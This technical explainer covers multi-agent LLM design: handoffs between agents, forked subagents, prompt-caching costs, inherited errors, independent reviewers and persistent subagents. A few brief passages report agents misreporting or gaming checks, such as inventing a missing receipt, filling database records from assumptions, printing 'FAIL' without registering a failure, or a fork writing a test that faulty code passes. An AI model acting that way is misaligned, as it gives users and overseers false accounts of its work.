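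Zeng and colleagues also labelled the problems in a sample of 106 runs, using AI to propose labels and checking them by hand. The most common problem was unreliable verification, such as a test that printed "FAIL" without registering a failure. Other agents tried to use a file from a result they had set aside, or invented a missing receipt. In one run, two plans passed their separate checks but together exceeded a limit on the whole task.

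Comparing pairs of runs revealed two ways agents failed only when results arrived one at a time. One was finishing too soon. In a scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer before a subagent had returned one of the two required sets of plans. Ending the run cancelled that subagent. With batched delivery, the same model received both sets and passed.

The other was acting before looking at the evidence. The task was to recover a database whose log of recent changes was encrypted. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 each opened the database before any report had arrived, without first backing up or decoding the log. They filled in the records from assumptions, leaving one value at 100 when it should have been 150. In the batched runs, both models decoded the log first. The subagents' reports did not contain the full answer in either mode, so the outcome depended on whether the main agent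 examined the log itself. These are individual cases, and Zeng and colleagues do not claim that the timing caused the failures.

In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues told the main agent to rebuild its entire remaining plan after every report, while keeping the work it had already finished. The replanning score rose from 39.7 to 42.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra, from 31.1 to 34.6 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 19.2 to 21.9 for Gemini 3 Flash High, and the agents made 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls. Zeng and colleagues do not report whether the agents rebuilt their plans, so the gain may be small because the agents often ignored the instruction or because a new plan rarely fixed the mistake.

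## What passes from one agent to another in a handoff?

After a support agent hands a conversation to a billing agent, the billing agent answers the customer until it passes the conversation on. The support agent doesn't wait for a report or carry on with other work.

The handoff pattern comes from Swarm, an experimental library that OpenAI released in 2024 as a sample, not for production use. *Orchestrating Agents*, the OpenAI guide that presents Swarm, starts with a single agent that begins to struggle as its instructions and tools grow. The guide's remedy is to write several smaller sets of instructions and tools and load whichever set fits the request. It compares the switch to a transferred phone call, except that the new agent already has everything the caller has said. Willison's *OpenAI Agents SDK* describes the Agents SDK, OpenAI's Python library for building agents, as Swarm's replacement.

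### A transfer, step by step

The harness gives the support agent one tool for each agent it may transfer to. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the SDK names each tool by adding the agent's name to "transfer_to_", so the tool for the billing agent is transfer_to_billing_agent. Suppose the customer with order 4417 complains again about two $60 charges, one of which her bank has already reversed.

| Step | Event | Active agent |
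|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer describes the two charges and mentions the bank's reversal | Support agent |
| 2 | The model requests a call to transfer_to_billing_agent | Support agent |
| 3 | The harness adds a short reply to that call, containing the new agent's name, and makes the billing agent active | Billing agent |
| 4 | The harness runs the model on the same conversation, now with the billing agent's instructions and tools | Billing agent |
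| 5 | The billing agent looks up the charges and finds no sign of the reversal | Billing agent |
| 6 | The billing agent asks the customer for the date on her bank's notice | Billing agent |
| 7 | The application saves the conversation and the name of the active agent | Billing agent |
| 8 | The customer replies, and the application sends her message to the billing agent | Billing agent |

This time the billing agent reads about the bank's reversal in the customer's own words. It can also ask her a question, which most call-and-return delegates cannot do.

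In OpenAI's sample code, every request to the model combines the active agent's instructions and tools with a shared list of messages. For the switch in step 3, the transfer tool returns an agent instead of text, and the harness makes that agent the active one while keeping the same list of messages. Both agents can run on the same model, and the tool's reply includes the instruction "Adopt persona immediately".

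Swapping the instructions probably makes prompt caching less useful. The instructions come at the start of the prompt, so the billing agent's first call would have to process the whole conversation again.

OpenAI's *Running agents* describes steps 1 to 6 as one run, which covers everything between a user's message and the next reply, however many agents take part. Each run needs a starting agent, so the application must keep track of which agent was active last. The SDK returns this in a property called last_agent, according to CodeSignal's programming lesson *Deep Dive into Agent Results and Chaining*. An application that always started with the support agent would send it the customer's reply, which might be only a date. The support agent could transfer her again, which would take another model call, or it might try to handle the refund itself.

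A transfer can also carry extra data. The developer can require the model to give a reason, which the application logs, or have the application start loading the payment records as soon as the transfer begins.

### What the new agent sees

By default, the new agent in OpenAI's SDK receives the entire conversation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer orders a black boot from a sales agent and then writes only that she wants a refund. The refund agent finds the order in the history and refunds the boot.

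The same history contains material meant for another agent. Suppose the support agent had changed the customer's delivery address before the transfer. The billing agent would see a call to an address tool that it does not have, and might try to use that tool. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) framework for testing AI models, has a filter for this problem. According to UK AISI's *Multi Agent*, removing old tool calls is sometimes necessary so that agents do not get confused about which tools they have.

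The previous agent's instructions can cause similar confusion. If the billing agent read the support agent's instruction to send payment questions to billing, it might try to transfer the customer to itself. Inspect therefore removes system messages, which hold an agent's standing instructions, whenever a conversation passes between agents. OpenAI's sample code avoids the problem by never storing instructions in the shared list.

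Even the messages about the transfer can hurt the receiving agent's performance. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures* (Fu-Hinthorn, 2025) tested a supervisor that delegated customer-service tasks to specialists. Hiding the supervisor's routing messages from the specialists was one of several changes that improved its results, but Fu-Hinthorn does not report how much this change contributed alone.

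Developers can change what the new agent sees with an input filter, a function that receives the history and returns an edited version. The SDK includes a built-in filter that removes all tool calls, though according to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*, it left some items behind until version 0.13.0. This filter would keep the customer's remark about the reversal, because she wrote it in an ordinary message. It would remove the order record the support agent had looked up, so the billing agent would have to fetch it again. A filter that kept only the last few messages could remove the remark as well, and the shop might then refund her twice.

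The source code in OpenAI's *Handoffs* reference lets a developer use a filter to shorten the new agent's input while keeping the full conversation in the session record. The saved conversation may therefore contain facts that the billing agent never received, so anyone investigating a mistake should check what the filter passed on.

The SDK can also pack the earlier conversation into a single message. OpenAI made this the default in version 0.6.0, with an opening line that identifies the text as the conversation between the user and the previous agent. It turned the feature off by default in version 0.7.0, and the Python documentation describes it as a beta that OpenAI is still stabilizing.

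The label may help because, in the raw history, the support agent's replies have the same "assistant" role as the billing agent's own. If the support agent had promised a refund, the billing agent could easily take the promise for its own and act as if bound by it. Putting the earlier conversation in one labelled message lets the billing agent tell that another agent made the promise, but may make individual details harder to pick out. OpenAI gives no measurements comparing the two formats.

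### Two meanings of "handoff"

In OpenAI's usage, a handoff moves ownership of the conversation to another agent. *A practical guide to building agents* calls it a "one way transfer". The developer can give the receiving agent a tool for transferring the conversation back, but the conversation returns only if that agent uses it.

In Inspect, a supervisor hands part of its work to another agent and continues when that agent finishes. In UK AISI's example, the supervisor must add 1 and 1 and then say which films were popular in 2020. It has an addition tool for the sum and a web-browsing agent for the films. The browsing agent sees the whole history, runs in its own loop, and adds its messages to the shared history when it finishes.

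Inspect's handoff is a form of call-and-return in which the two agents share their history. If the shop worked this way, the billing agent would read the customer's whole complaint, but all its lookups would end up in the context of the support agent, which would write the reply. Sharing the history solves the problem of incomplete task messages but gives up the main benefit of delegating, which is keeping the delegate's work out of the caller's context. A developer can recover much of that benefit with a filter that returns only the delegate's last message. Inspect can also offer the same agent as an ordinary tool, which receives one piece of text and returns its last message.

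Docker avoids the ambiguity with a separate tool for each meaning. According to Docker's *Handoff Tool*, the transfer_task tool delegates part of the work and collects the result, while the handoff tool lets the receiving agent continue with the user.

LangChain credits OpenAI with coining the term "handoff" but defines it more broadly in *Handoffs*. A tool changes a stored variable, such as the name of the active agent, and the system reads that variable to decide how to behave next. The variable persists between messages, so a LangChain application built this way already has the record that an application using OpenAI's SDK must keep itself.

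The variable can also refer to steps that a single agent handles. LangChain recommends this simpler version for most uses. The agent changes its instructions and tools as the conversation moves from step to step. For example, an agent can offer a repair only after it has recorded whether the customer's phone is under warranty. The shop could hide its refund tool in the same way until the agent has recorded what the bank did. This enforces the order of the steps, though the agent could still record a wrong answer.

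With separate agents, LangChain recommends adding only two messages to the shared conversation: the tool call that requests the transfer and an artificial reply to it. Both are necessary because models expect every tool call to have a reply, and a history without one may cause errors. The new agent doesn't receive the sender's internal steps. If it needs to know about them, LangChain suggests summarizing them in the reply.

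| System | What the new agent reads | Who answers the user | Who is active afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | The whole conversation, unless a filter changes it | The new agent | The new agent, if the application remembers it |
| LangChain, separate agents | The shared conversation, without the sender's internal steps | The new agent | The agent named in the stored variable |
| LangChain, single agent | The whole conversation | The same agent, with new instructions and tools | The same agent, at the step named in the stored variable |
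| Inspect | The whole conversation, without system messages | The supervisor | The supervisor |

### No caller to return to

OpenAI's handoff is similar to a tail call in programming. When one function calls another, the program normally keeps the caller's place, and the caller resumes with the result. If the call is the last thing the caller does, the program can discard that place and return the result straight to the function that called the caller. Similarly, when a support agent hands off to a billing agent, the billing agent's answer goes to the customer, and no unfinished call from the support agent is waiting for it.

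A transfer back is therefore a new call. Suppose the customer also asked for a new delivery address, and the support agent transferred her to the billing agent before changing it. If the billing agent sends her back, the support agent starts again by reading the history. It has no saved list of unfinished work, so it will change the address only if it identifies the request again from the history.

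### Handoff or tool call

The same billing agent can receive a handoff or act as a tool. When it is a tool, the support agent rewords its answer for the customer and can introduce mistakes. Most of the errors Fu-Hinthorn saw with the supervisor came from this rewording, which he compares to the children's game of telephone. He reduced them by giving the supervisor a tool that forwarded a specialist's reply unchanged. In a handoff, the specialist replies to the customer directly.

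A handoff can also need fewer model calls. LangChain's *Multi-agent* counts them for three made-up requests:

| Request | Handoff | Specialist as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a coffee | 3 calls | 4 calls |
| Buy a coffee, then ask for another (total) | 5 calls | 8 calls |
| Compare three programming languages | At least 7 calls, about 14,000 tokens or more | 5 calls, about 9,000 tokens |

With a handoff, ordering one coffee takes three model calls, one for the first agent to transfer the customer and two for the coffee agent to place the order and reply. When the coffee agent is a tool, it reports to the main agent instead, which needs a fourth call to write the answer. A second coffee takes only two more calls after a handoff because the coffee agent is still active, while the tool version repeats all four.

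The result is reversed for the comparison of languages, because the main agent can consult three specialists at once, while handoffs must happen one after another and each agent reads a longer history than the one before.

When a request has two parts, handoffs can take fewer model calls than using the specialists as tools, but the customer may wait longer. Suppose a customer wants a refund and a new address, the shop has a billing agent and a delivery agent, and each specialist needs one tool call. With handoffs, the support agent transfers her to billing, the billing agent makes the refund and transfers her to delivery, and the delivery agent changes the address and replies. That takes five model calls in a row, or six if the billing agent can only send her back to support. With the specialists as tools, the support agent and the two specialists make two model calls each, for a total of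 six. But the specialists can work at the same time, so the customer waits for only four calls in a row.

Handoffs work less well when the request changes midway, because an agent handling billing must recognise that the new request is outside its job and transfer the customer. OpenAI's sample code gives each specialist a tool for returning the customer to the triage agent, which sorts incoming requests. Only the triage agent can call in a human, so a sales agent asked for a person must first send the customer back to triage.

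### Agents that pass a case back and forth

LangChain's example code has a sales agent and a support agent that can transfer customers to each other. It instructs the sales agent to transfer technical issues and the support agent to transfer questions about prices. If a customer asks for a discount because her device is faulty, the sales agent could follow its instructions and send her to support for the fault, and the support agent could follow its own and send her back for the discount. The example stops only when an agent replies without requesting a tool, and it does not count transfers.

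The depth limits that most harnesses place on nested delegates would not stop this, because handoffs do not nest. Each agent has finished its part when the next one starts. OpenAI's SDK instead lets the developer set a maximum number of turns for a run, after which the run ends with an error or with a reply the developer has prepared, such as a request to narrow the question. The limit applies to one run, so if each agent asks the customer something before transferring her, every reply starts a new run and the case can go back and forth indefinitely.

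Some frameworks block the loop by preventing agents from delegating. According to Augment Code's *Swarm vs Supervisor*, CrewAI, another framework for building agents, turns off delegation by specialists by default. This also prevents a billing agent from passing a customer directly to delivery. With OpenAI's SDK, a developer can restrict transfers more narrowly by hiding a transfer tool depending on the state of the conversation. The shop could hide the transfer back to any agent that has already passed the case on, which would force the billing agent to reply or call in a human. The shop's staff could use the logged reasons for each transfer to find the overlapping instructions.

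A loop can also repeat any other action the developer has attached to the transfer. LangChain asks developers to decide whether a transfer to sales should also open a support ticket. If it does, a customer transferred back and forth four times could end up with several tickets for one complaint.

### Requests that no agent owns

Some requests, such as a question about how the shop stores customers' data, fit none of the specialists. An agent that calls specialists as tools is still responsible for such a request and can at least tell the customer that it has no answer. In a handoff system, the active agent has to answer outside its role or transfer the customer to whichever agent seems closest.

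In OpenAI's sample code, the triage agent can only transfer customers or escalate to a human, and its escalation tool has the instruction "Only call this if explicitly asked to". A customer whose question fits no department would therefore reach a person only if she asked for one. The instruction keeps routine cases away from staff, but a shop that relied on handoffs would need an exception for requests that no agent can handle.

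After a handoff, there may be no agent responsible for the whole request, even if each part is assigned to one. Suppose a billing agent issues a refund, then a delivery agent changes the customer's address and writes the last reply. The delivery agent can see the refund, but its job does not require it to check whether the refund was right or whether the customer asked for anything else. The support agent that took the original request is no longer in the conversation and cannot step in if a specialist fails. The SDK's checks on user input also run only for the first agent in the chain.

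A developer can tell the last specialist to transfer the customer back to the support agent for a final check, but the model decides whether to make that transfer and may skip it. The check is more reliable if the application's own code starts a reviewing agent before the reply goes out. Inspect has a function that runs chosen agents in a fixed order set by the developer. The review makes the customer wait for at least one more model call, which cancels the saving from the handoff on a simple request.

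## What does a forked subagent inherit, and when does it pay?

According to Anthropic, a fork in Claude Code starts with the standing instructions, tools, model and message history of the conversation it came from, and returns only its final result.

Suppose a programmer has been adding a login page with Claude, and the conversation has reached 100,000 tokens. It contains the specification, the files Claude has read and the programmer's decisions. The page now needs tests. A fresh subagent would need a long brief or would have to reread most of the files. A fork inherits the conversation, so it needs only the instruction to write the tests.

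The programmer can start a fork with /subtask, or Claude can start one while fork mode is on. Anthropic recommends forks for tasks where any other subagent would need too much background, and for trying several approaches from the same starting point.

### How Mastra and Codex copy the context

In Mastra, a framework for building agents, a forked subagent is the invoker's own agent running on a copy of the conversation. A developer can give the subagent its own instructions, tools and model, but according to Mastra's *Subagents*, the fork doesn't use them. Only the subagent's description matters, because the invoker reads it when deciding whether to delegate. A fork therefore can't be specialized, and Mastra recommends an ordinary subagent for a self-contained task that would benefit from fewer tools, narrower instructions or a cheaper model.

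Codex has a setting that passes on either the full conversation or only the last few turns, according to *Multi-Agent Architecture*, sugarforever's third-party guide to the Codex source code. A shorter copy takes up less of the delegate's context, but it may leave out a decision the programmer made in the first ten minutes.

Codex handles settings separately from the conversation. According to OpenAI, a custom agent inherits the parent session's model, sandbox mode (the limits on what commands can touch) and connections to outside tools, unless its own file sets them.

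Some systems use "fork" for subagents that inherit no conversation history. *Mosaic* (2026), a paper on training agents that work across several sessions, gives its main agent a "fork" function, but each subagent it starts has a fresh context and can only search and visit web pages. In Claude Code, a skill with the setting "context: fork" also runs without the conversation history.

### The Unix operation of the same name

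In Unix, fork copies a running program, including its memory, and the two copies then run separately. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) runs each agent as an operating-system process. When a Quine agent forks, the child receives a new task and a copy of the parent's environment variables (short named settings). One passage in the paper says the child also inherits the parent's context history, but the paper's diagram of an agent's life and its account of delegation both give the child an empty context. On that reading, Quine's fork produces an ordinary fresh delegate.

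| | Unix fork | Quine's fork | Claude Code's fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Copied | Empty | The conversation, copied |
| Settings | Copied | Copied | Same instructions, tools and model |
| Files | Shared | Shared by default | Shared, unless the fork has its own working copy |

A parent agent and its forks share the same files. If Claude forks twice, once to add password rules to the login page and once to add error messages, both forks start with the same version of the page in their contexts. If the first fork saves its change and the second then writes out the whole file from the version in its context, the password rules disappear.

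Claude Code can keep forks from editing the same files by giving each one its own git worktree, a separate working copy of the code repository. Someone then combines the changes afterwards. The harness enforces the separation by blocking commands that would run in the main copy. It also refuses a Bash command if it cannot tell from the text that any git operation will stay inside the worktree. For PowerShell commands, it checks only where they run.

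A separate worktree gives each fork its own copy of the repository's files, but forks that write to the same test database can still interfere with each other. Git also normally creates a worktree from a commit, so a fork's context may describe recent edits that are missing from its files.

### Why a fork is cheap to start

A fork carries a large context, which would be expensive at full price. Prompt caching makes it much cheaper, as long as the start of the request exactly matches text the provider has recently processed. Anthropic's *prompt caching* explains that after any change, the provider must reprocess everything that follows, including unchanged files.

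The invoker's last request began with its instructions and tools, followed by the conversation. The fork's first request begins the same way and adds a short task at the end, so almost all of it comes from the cache. A fresh subagent's request begins with different instructions, so the cache match fails there and the provider charges full price for everything that follows, even if the subagent reads the same files.

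This is why a fork cannot easily have fewer tools than its invoker. The tool descriptions are part of the shared beginning, so removing one would break the match. A partial copy in Codex probably has the same problem, because the match would end where the missing turns should be.

Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text on most Claude models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1. Storing text in the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal price, and storing it for an hour costs twice the normal price.

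### When a fork costs less

In this example, one unit is the price of one ordinary input token, and the totals exclude the text the agents write and the growth of their contexts. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, a fork that inherits 100,000 tokens costs 10,000 units per turn (one call to the model). A fresh delegate starts with a 5,000-token brief and must read 60,000 tokens of files before it can work, so its first turn costs 65,000 units and each later turn costs 6,500.

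The fork is cheaper than the fresh delegate for up to 16 turns, at which point it has cost 160,000 units and the fresh delegate 162,500. It is more expensive from the 17th turn, when the totals are 170,000 and 169,000.

More generally, let H be the number of tokens the fork inherits, F the number the fresh delegate needs, and c the price of cached text as a fraction of the normal price. After n turns the fork costs cHn, and the fresh delegate costs F + cF(n − 1). If H is larger than F, the fork is cheaper while

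n < F(1 − c) / (c(H − F)).

The lower the cached price, the longer a fork stays cheaper than a fresh delegate. The last column below also includes the 1.25 rate for storing the fresh delegate's text for five minutes.

| Price of cached text | Fork cheaper for up to | The same, with the storage charge |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth (most Claude models) | 16 turns | 21 turns |
| A twentieth (Opus 5.5) | 35 turns | 44 turns |
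| A fortieth (Fable 5.1) | 72 turns | 90 turns |

If the fresh delegate has nothing to re-read and cached input is billed at a tenth of the normal price, its first turn costs 5,000 units and each later turn costs 500, so it is cheaper than the fork from the start. If cached input is billed at a fortieth, each of the fork's turns costs only 2,500 units, and the fork's total stays slightly lower for the first two turns, then becomes higher.

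At the other extreme, a fresh delegate that needed everything in the invoker's context would never become cheaper than a fork, because F would be at least as large as H. Anthropic says a fork costs less than a fresh subagent for tasks that need the same context, and this is the case where that always holds.

The example assumes that the invoker's text is still in the cache. If the programmer types /subtask after returning from lunch, that text may have expired. Storing the fork's 100,000 tokens again would cost 125,000 units, while storing the fresh delegate's 65,000 tokens would cost 81,250, so the fork would be more expensive from the first turn.

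A fresh delegate can also run on a cheaper model. Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching* lists these prices per million tokens:

| Model | Input, stored in the cache | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 |

If the invoker runs on Fable 5.2, so does its fork, and each of the fork's turns costs $0.02 for cached input. A fresh delegate on Opus 5.5 costs $0.325 for input on its first turn and $0.013 on each later one, so on input alone the fork is cheaper for up to 44 turns. If each agent also writes 1,000 tokens per turn, that adds $0.04 to each of the fork's turns and $0.02 to each of the delegate's, and the fork is cheaper for only 11 turns.

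The example leaves out two things that favour the fork. A fresh delegate usually needs more than one turn to read 60,000 tokens before it can begin. The invoker also has to write the brief in output tokens, which are the most expensive kind. However, a fork starts with a long context, so it will reach its context limit sooner.

### Forks that try to fork

A fork in Claude Code can't start another fork. Anthropic states the rule without giving a reason. Mastra says it disables the delegation tool inside a fork "to prevent infinite nesting".

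Endless delegation seems a particular danger for forks. Ehrlich and Blackman described agents that passed on their whole task in an identical prompt. A fork's context is almost identical to its invoker's, including the request and the reasoning that led the invoker to delegate, so the fork could easily decide to delegate too.

Claude Code seems to ban forks only from forking again, so a fork can probably still start fresh subagents until it reaches the nesting limit. Other subagents lose the delegation tool at that limit, but a fork keeps the tool in its list and gets an error when it calls it. Anthropic doesn't explain this exception, but keeping the tool leaves the fork's tool descriptions identical to the invoker's, which preserves the cache match.

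Quine lets its agents fork repeatedly, which costs less when each child starts with an empty context. In one run, Ke gave an agent eight turns to search 1,000 files for one with unusual content. The agent started ten workers, and some of them started 25 more in total, making 36 sessions. If each of the 35 children had inherited 100,000 tokens, reading those tokens at a tenth of the normal price would have cost as much as 350,000 full-price tokens on the children's first turns alone.

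### Inherited mistakes

A fork also inherits any errors in the invoker's context, along with any harmful instructions the invoker has read. Suppose the specification for the login page requires passwords of at least 12 characters, but Claude misread it as 10 and wrote the code accordingly. A fork that writes the tests inherits the misreading and the work based on it. The fork might notice the error, since the specification is also in its context, but it might instead write a test that accepts 10-character passwords, which the faulty code would pass.

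Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, tested how much inherited conclusions affect a delegate. In one task, the model reads a list of purchases and chooses the category with the highest total. The list alone is enough to show that the answer is dining, but an earlier note says that groceries lead, which was true before the last dining purchases came in.

Each model, a version of Qwen3, did the tasks under three conditions. A fresh delegate received only the evidence. A delegate with a curated handoff also received a note with the correct conclusion. A delegate with full inheritance received the evidence, the correct note and between 1 and 32 copies of the outdated note. Each task had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%.

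| Model size (parameters) | Fresh | Curated handoff | Full, 1 outdated copy | Full, 32 outdated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 53% | 82% | 64% | 53% |
| 1.7 billion | 66% | 97% | 90% | 47% |
| 4 billion | 82% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 8 billion | 85% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| 14 billion | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the inherited context held one outdated note alongside the correct one, full inheritance beat a fresh start for every model, because the correct note saved the delegate from working out the answer. With 32 copies of the outdated note, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse than with a fresh start, while the three largest models were barely affected. Curated handoff did at least as well as full inheritance throughout, but the researchers supplied the correct conclusion themselves, and a real invoker might choose the wrong one.

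The 32-copy result probably overstates the danger of copying a whole conversation. The outdated notes came after the correct one, to imitate an agent that keeps repeating an old summary, whereas in an ordinary conversation the correction comes last. When Hu and Ramachandran put the outdated notes first in a smaller test, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did better with full inheritance than with a fresh start.

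The login example is closer to another of their tests, in which the delegate saw the evidence and the outdated notes but no correction. The 4-billion model fell from 85% to 10% and the 8-billion model from 84% to 6%, although both could have worked out the answer from the evidence. The larger models had coped with outdated notes because they could compare them with a correct note. A fork is therefore most at risk from a mistake its invoker has not noticed, because the conversation contains no correction. This test used 32 copies of the wrong conclusion, so a single error might do much less harm.

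In a further experiment, the invoker wrote the notes that the delegate inherited, first from part of the data and then from all of it. The 1.7-billion-parameter model again did worse than a fresh delegate. In the runs where the invoker had reached a wrong conclusion and then corrected it, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did better than fresh delegates. These experiments used small models in the researchers' own harness, so they are weak evidence of how often a fork of a current Claude or GPT model would follow an inherited mistake.

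### Why a reviewer should usually start fresh

Soldani (2026) writes in *Claude Code Complete* that one of the main risks of Claude Code is casually creating a subagent that inherits the conversation it was supposed to audit independently.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared reviews with and without that history. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, then reviewed them under four conditions. The score is F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of planted errors found.

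| What the reviewer saw | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the finished work | 28.6% |
| The full history of producing it | 27.1% |
| The finished work and the original request | 23.8% |
| The full history and a first review | 21.7% |

A second review in the same session was clearly worse than a review in a fresh one. But the fresh reviewer was not reliably better than a single reviewer with the full history, the closest of the four conditions to a fork, and came first in only one of three runs. Reviewers with the full history also wrote in Korean, the language of the list of planted errors, while the others wrote in English. Song left out one run of the single review because it could not be confirmed as genuine model output. Including that run would have made the fresh reviewer's advantage statistically significant.

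The evidence for fresh reviewers is therefore weaker than the usual advice suggests. The advice is still reasonable, because a fresh reviewer uses few tokens when the work is short. Song puts a review at about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 for the session that produced the work.

A fresh start does not guarantee that a reviewer is independent. The reviewer may run on the same model as the invoker and share its blind spots, and the invoker writes the reviewer's task message. If Claude misreads the specification and tells a fresh reviewer to check that the page accepts 10-character passwords, it passes the misreading on. The message should point to the specification and leave out Claude's interpretation of it.

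## How do subagents persist, and what ends them?

Most delegates, including forks, do one task and report back. Suppose the billing agent has refunded a duplicate charge, and an hour later the customer asks which card the money went to. If the support agent can still reach that billing agent, the answer is in its history, and no new agent has to look up the order again.

Claude Code has four arrangements that could go by the name "persistent", and they end in different ways.

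| What persists | What it keeps | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A finished subagent that Claude can resume | Its full history | Deletion of its transcript, by default after 30 days |
| A running subagent that accepts messages | The context it is working in | Finishing, failing, reaching its turn limit, or a stop command |
| A memory directory | Notes that later subagents of the same kind read | Deletion of the files |
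| An independent session | A whole conversation, with no invoker above it | The user stopping or deleting it |

### From start to deletion

When a Claude Code subagent finishes, Claude usually receives an agent ID along with the report. To give the subagent more work, Claude calls the SendMessage tool with that ID and a message. The harness then starts a new run of the same subagent in the background, with its history intact. Calling the delegation tool again would create a new subagent with no history, even if it were the same type.

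The table shows the states a subagent can pass through, according to Anthropic.

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Running | It writes its last message | Finished |
| Running | It reaches its turn limit | Finished, with its output marked as partial |
| Running | The model provider keeps returning errors | Failed |
| Running | Claude stops it | Stopped |
| Finished, failed or stopped | Claude sends it a message | Running again, under the same ID |
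| Finished, failed or stopped | The user closes the session | Out of reach until the user resumes that session |
| Finished, failed or stopped | The retention period passes | Gone |

A finished subagent uses no tokens, because it exists only as a transcript file on the user's machine. The file is separate from the main conversation, so compacting that conversation doesn't change it. The built-in agents for exploring code and planning can finish without giving Claude an ID, and Anthropic recommends other subagents for work that will continue.

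A resumed subagent keeps the tools it had in its first run, so one that started in the foreground keeps the larger foreground set even though it now runs in the background. Before version 2.1.304, a subagent could forget its most recent work if Claude messaged it right after it finished.

OpenAI's hosted multi-agent service has a similar set of operations:

| Operation | Claude Code | OpenAI's hosted service |
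|---|---|---|
| Start | The delegation tool | spawn_agent |
| Address | An agent ID, or a name if the agent has one | A path, such as /root/reviewer/tester |
| Message | SendMessage | send_message |
| Resume with more work | SendMessage | followup_task |
| Collect a result | The harness sends a notification | wait_agent |
| List | /tasks, for the user | list_agents |
| Stop | TaskStop | interrupt_agent, which keeps the agent's context |
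| Close | No separate tool | No separate action |

OpenAI separates two operations that Claude Code combines. The send_message action puts a message in a queue without starting a new turn, while followup_task assigns work and starts or resumes the agent. So if the support agent used send_message to tell a finished billing agent about the bank's reversal, the billing agent would not read the message until something else started its next turn.

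The wait_agent action waits for an update in the calling agent's mailbox, and that update may not be a final report. OpenAI warns in the guide to its hosted agent sessions that a completed wait does not mean the subagent has finished its task.

Rombaut found five delegation tools in Codex's source code, for starting an agent, sending it input, resuming it, waiting for it and closing it. A third-party guide, *Codex CLI Multi-Agent Orchestration v2* (2026), lists an agent's possible states as active, idle and closed. In June, OpenAI listed closing agent threads among the jobs that Codex handles itself.

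### Names, paths and the wrong recipient

An agent ID is unique but hard to remember. In sessions that start with Claude Code's agent teams feature enabled, Claude can also give a subagent a name, which is easier to use but not always unique.

Suppose a delegate named "billing" tells the support agent that it is ready to refund a duplicate charge on order 4417. The support agent then starts another delegate, also named "billing", for order 5120, where the second charge is only a temporary hold. If the support agent tells "billing" to go ahead with the refund, the message could reach the second delegate, which might refund $60 that the shop never collected.

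Claude Code guards against this by checking that a name still refers to the agent it reached earlier in the conversation. If a newer agent has taken the name, the harness blocks the message and returns an error that identifies the newer agent. Claude can then use the earlier agent's ID instead. The check covers only the current conversation and resets when the user clears that conversation.

Names can also stop working when the user resumes a session. Those that Claude gave from the main conversation since its last compaction still work, but older ones do not. The user can find an older agent's ID in files that Claude Code keeps beside the transcripts. One message to that ID makes the agent's name work again, unless a newer agent has taken the name.

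OpenAI's paths reduce the problem by including the agent's position in the tree. If the reviewer starts a tester, its path is /root/reviewer/tester, which differs from the path of a tester that the researcher starts. Unlike an arbitrary ID, a path also shows which agent delegated the work.

### Notes for the next subagent

A memory directory passes information to later subagents without preserving any individual subagent. A developer turns it on in the subagent's definition. Each new subagent of that kind then starts with instructions for using the directory and up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main file, MEMORY.md.

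The shop's billing agent might record that one bank lists reversals under a different reference number from the original payment. A billing agent started a month later would have this note but none of the conversations behind it. To answer the customer's question about her card, the support agent would still need to resume the old delegate or look up the order.

Anthropic recommends asking the subagent to consult its memory before starting a task and update it afterwards. For most uses, it recommends keeping the memory directory with the project, where a team can share it through version control. Developers could then review the notes as they review code, which is harder to do with a transcript.

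Turning on memory also gives the subagent tools for reading, writing and editing files, so a code reviewer limited to reading and searching would gain the ability to write. To keep it read-only, a developer would have to give up the memory or enforce the restriction another way.

### Teams that talk among themselves

In an agent team, one Claude Code session acts as the lead and starts others as teammates. Each teammate has its own context and does not receive the lead's conversation. Agent teams are experimental and off by default, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*.

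Every agent on the team has a mailbox file on the user's machine. The harness delivers a message by writing it to the recipient's file, and returns an error to the sender if the write fails. When a teammate finishes its turn, the harness notifies the lead and includes the teammate's final answer.

Most teams also have a shared task list. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and no teammate can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. A teammate that finishes one task can claim the next available one without asking the lead. The harness uses a file lock during each claim so that two teammates cannot take the same task.

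Suppose one agent is building the database for a login page while another builds the form, and the database agent renames a field that the form uses. On a team, it can tell the form agent directly. In a tree where subagents report only to the lead, the lead learns the new name from the database agent's report and has to pass it on. By then, the form agent may have finished the form using the old name.

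An advantage of the tree is that the lead reads every finding. Teammates can settle something between themselves without the lead receiving a copy, so the lead's summary may leave it out. A lead with five subagents has five lines of communication, but a lead and five teammates who can all message one another have 15, so more conversations can go wrong. Teammates can also end up waiting for each other.

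The two structures are becoming less distinct. Named Claude Code subagents can message one another without being teammates. Codex made a similar change in early 2026, according to *Multi-Agent v2 in Codex CLI* (2026). Its subagents could previously communicate only with their parent, but the new design gave agents path addresses and let them message one another.

Anthropic documents several limitations of teams:

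- Resuming a session does not restore teammates that ran inside the lead's terminal, which is the default. The lead may try to message teammates that no longer exist.
- A session can have only one team, the lead cannot change, and teammates cannot start teammates of their own.
- Teammates sometimes forget to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it.
- Teammates do not get separate working copies of the code, so Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* advises giving each teammate its own set of files.

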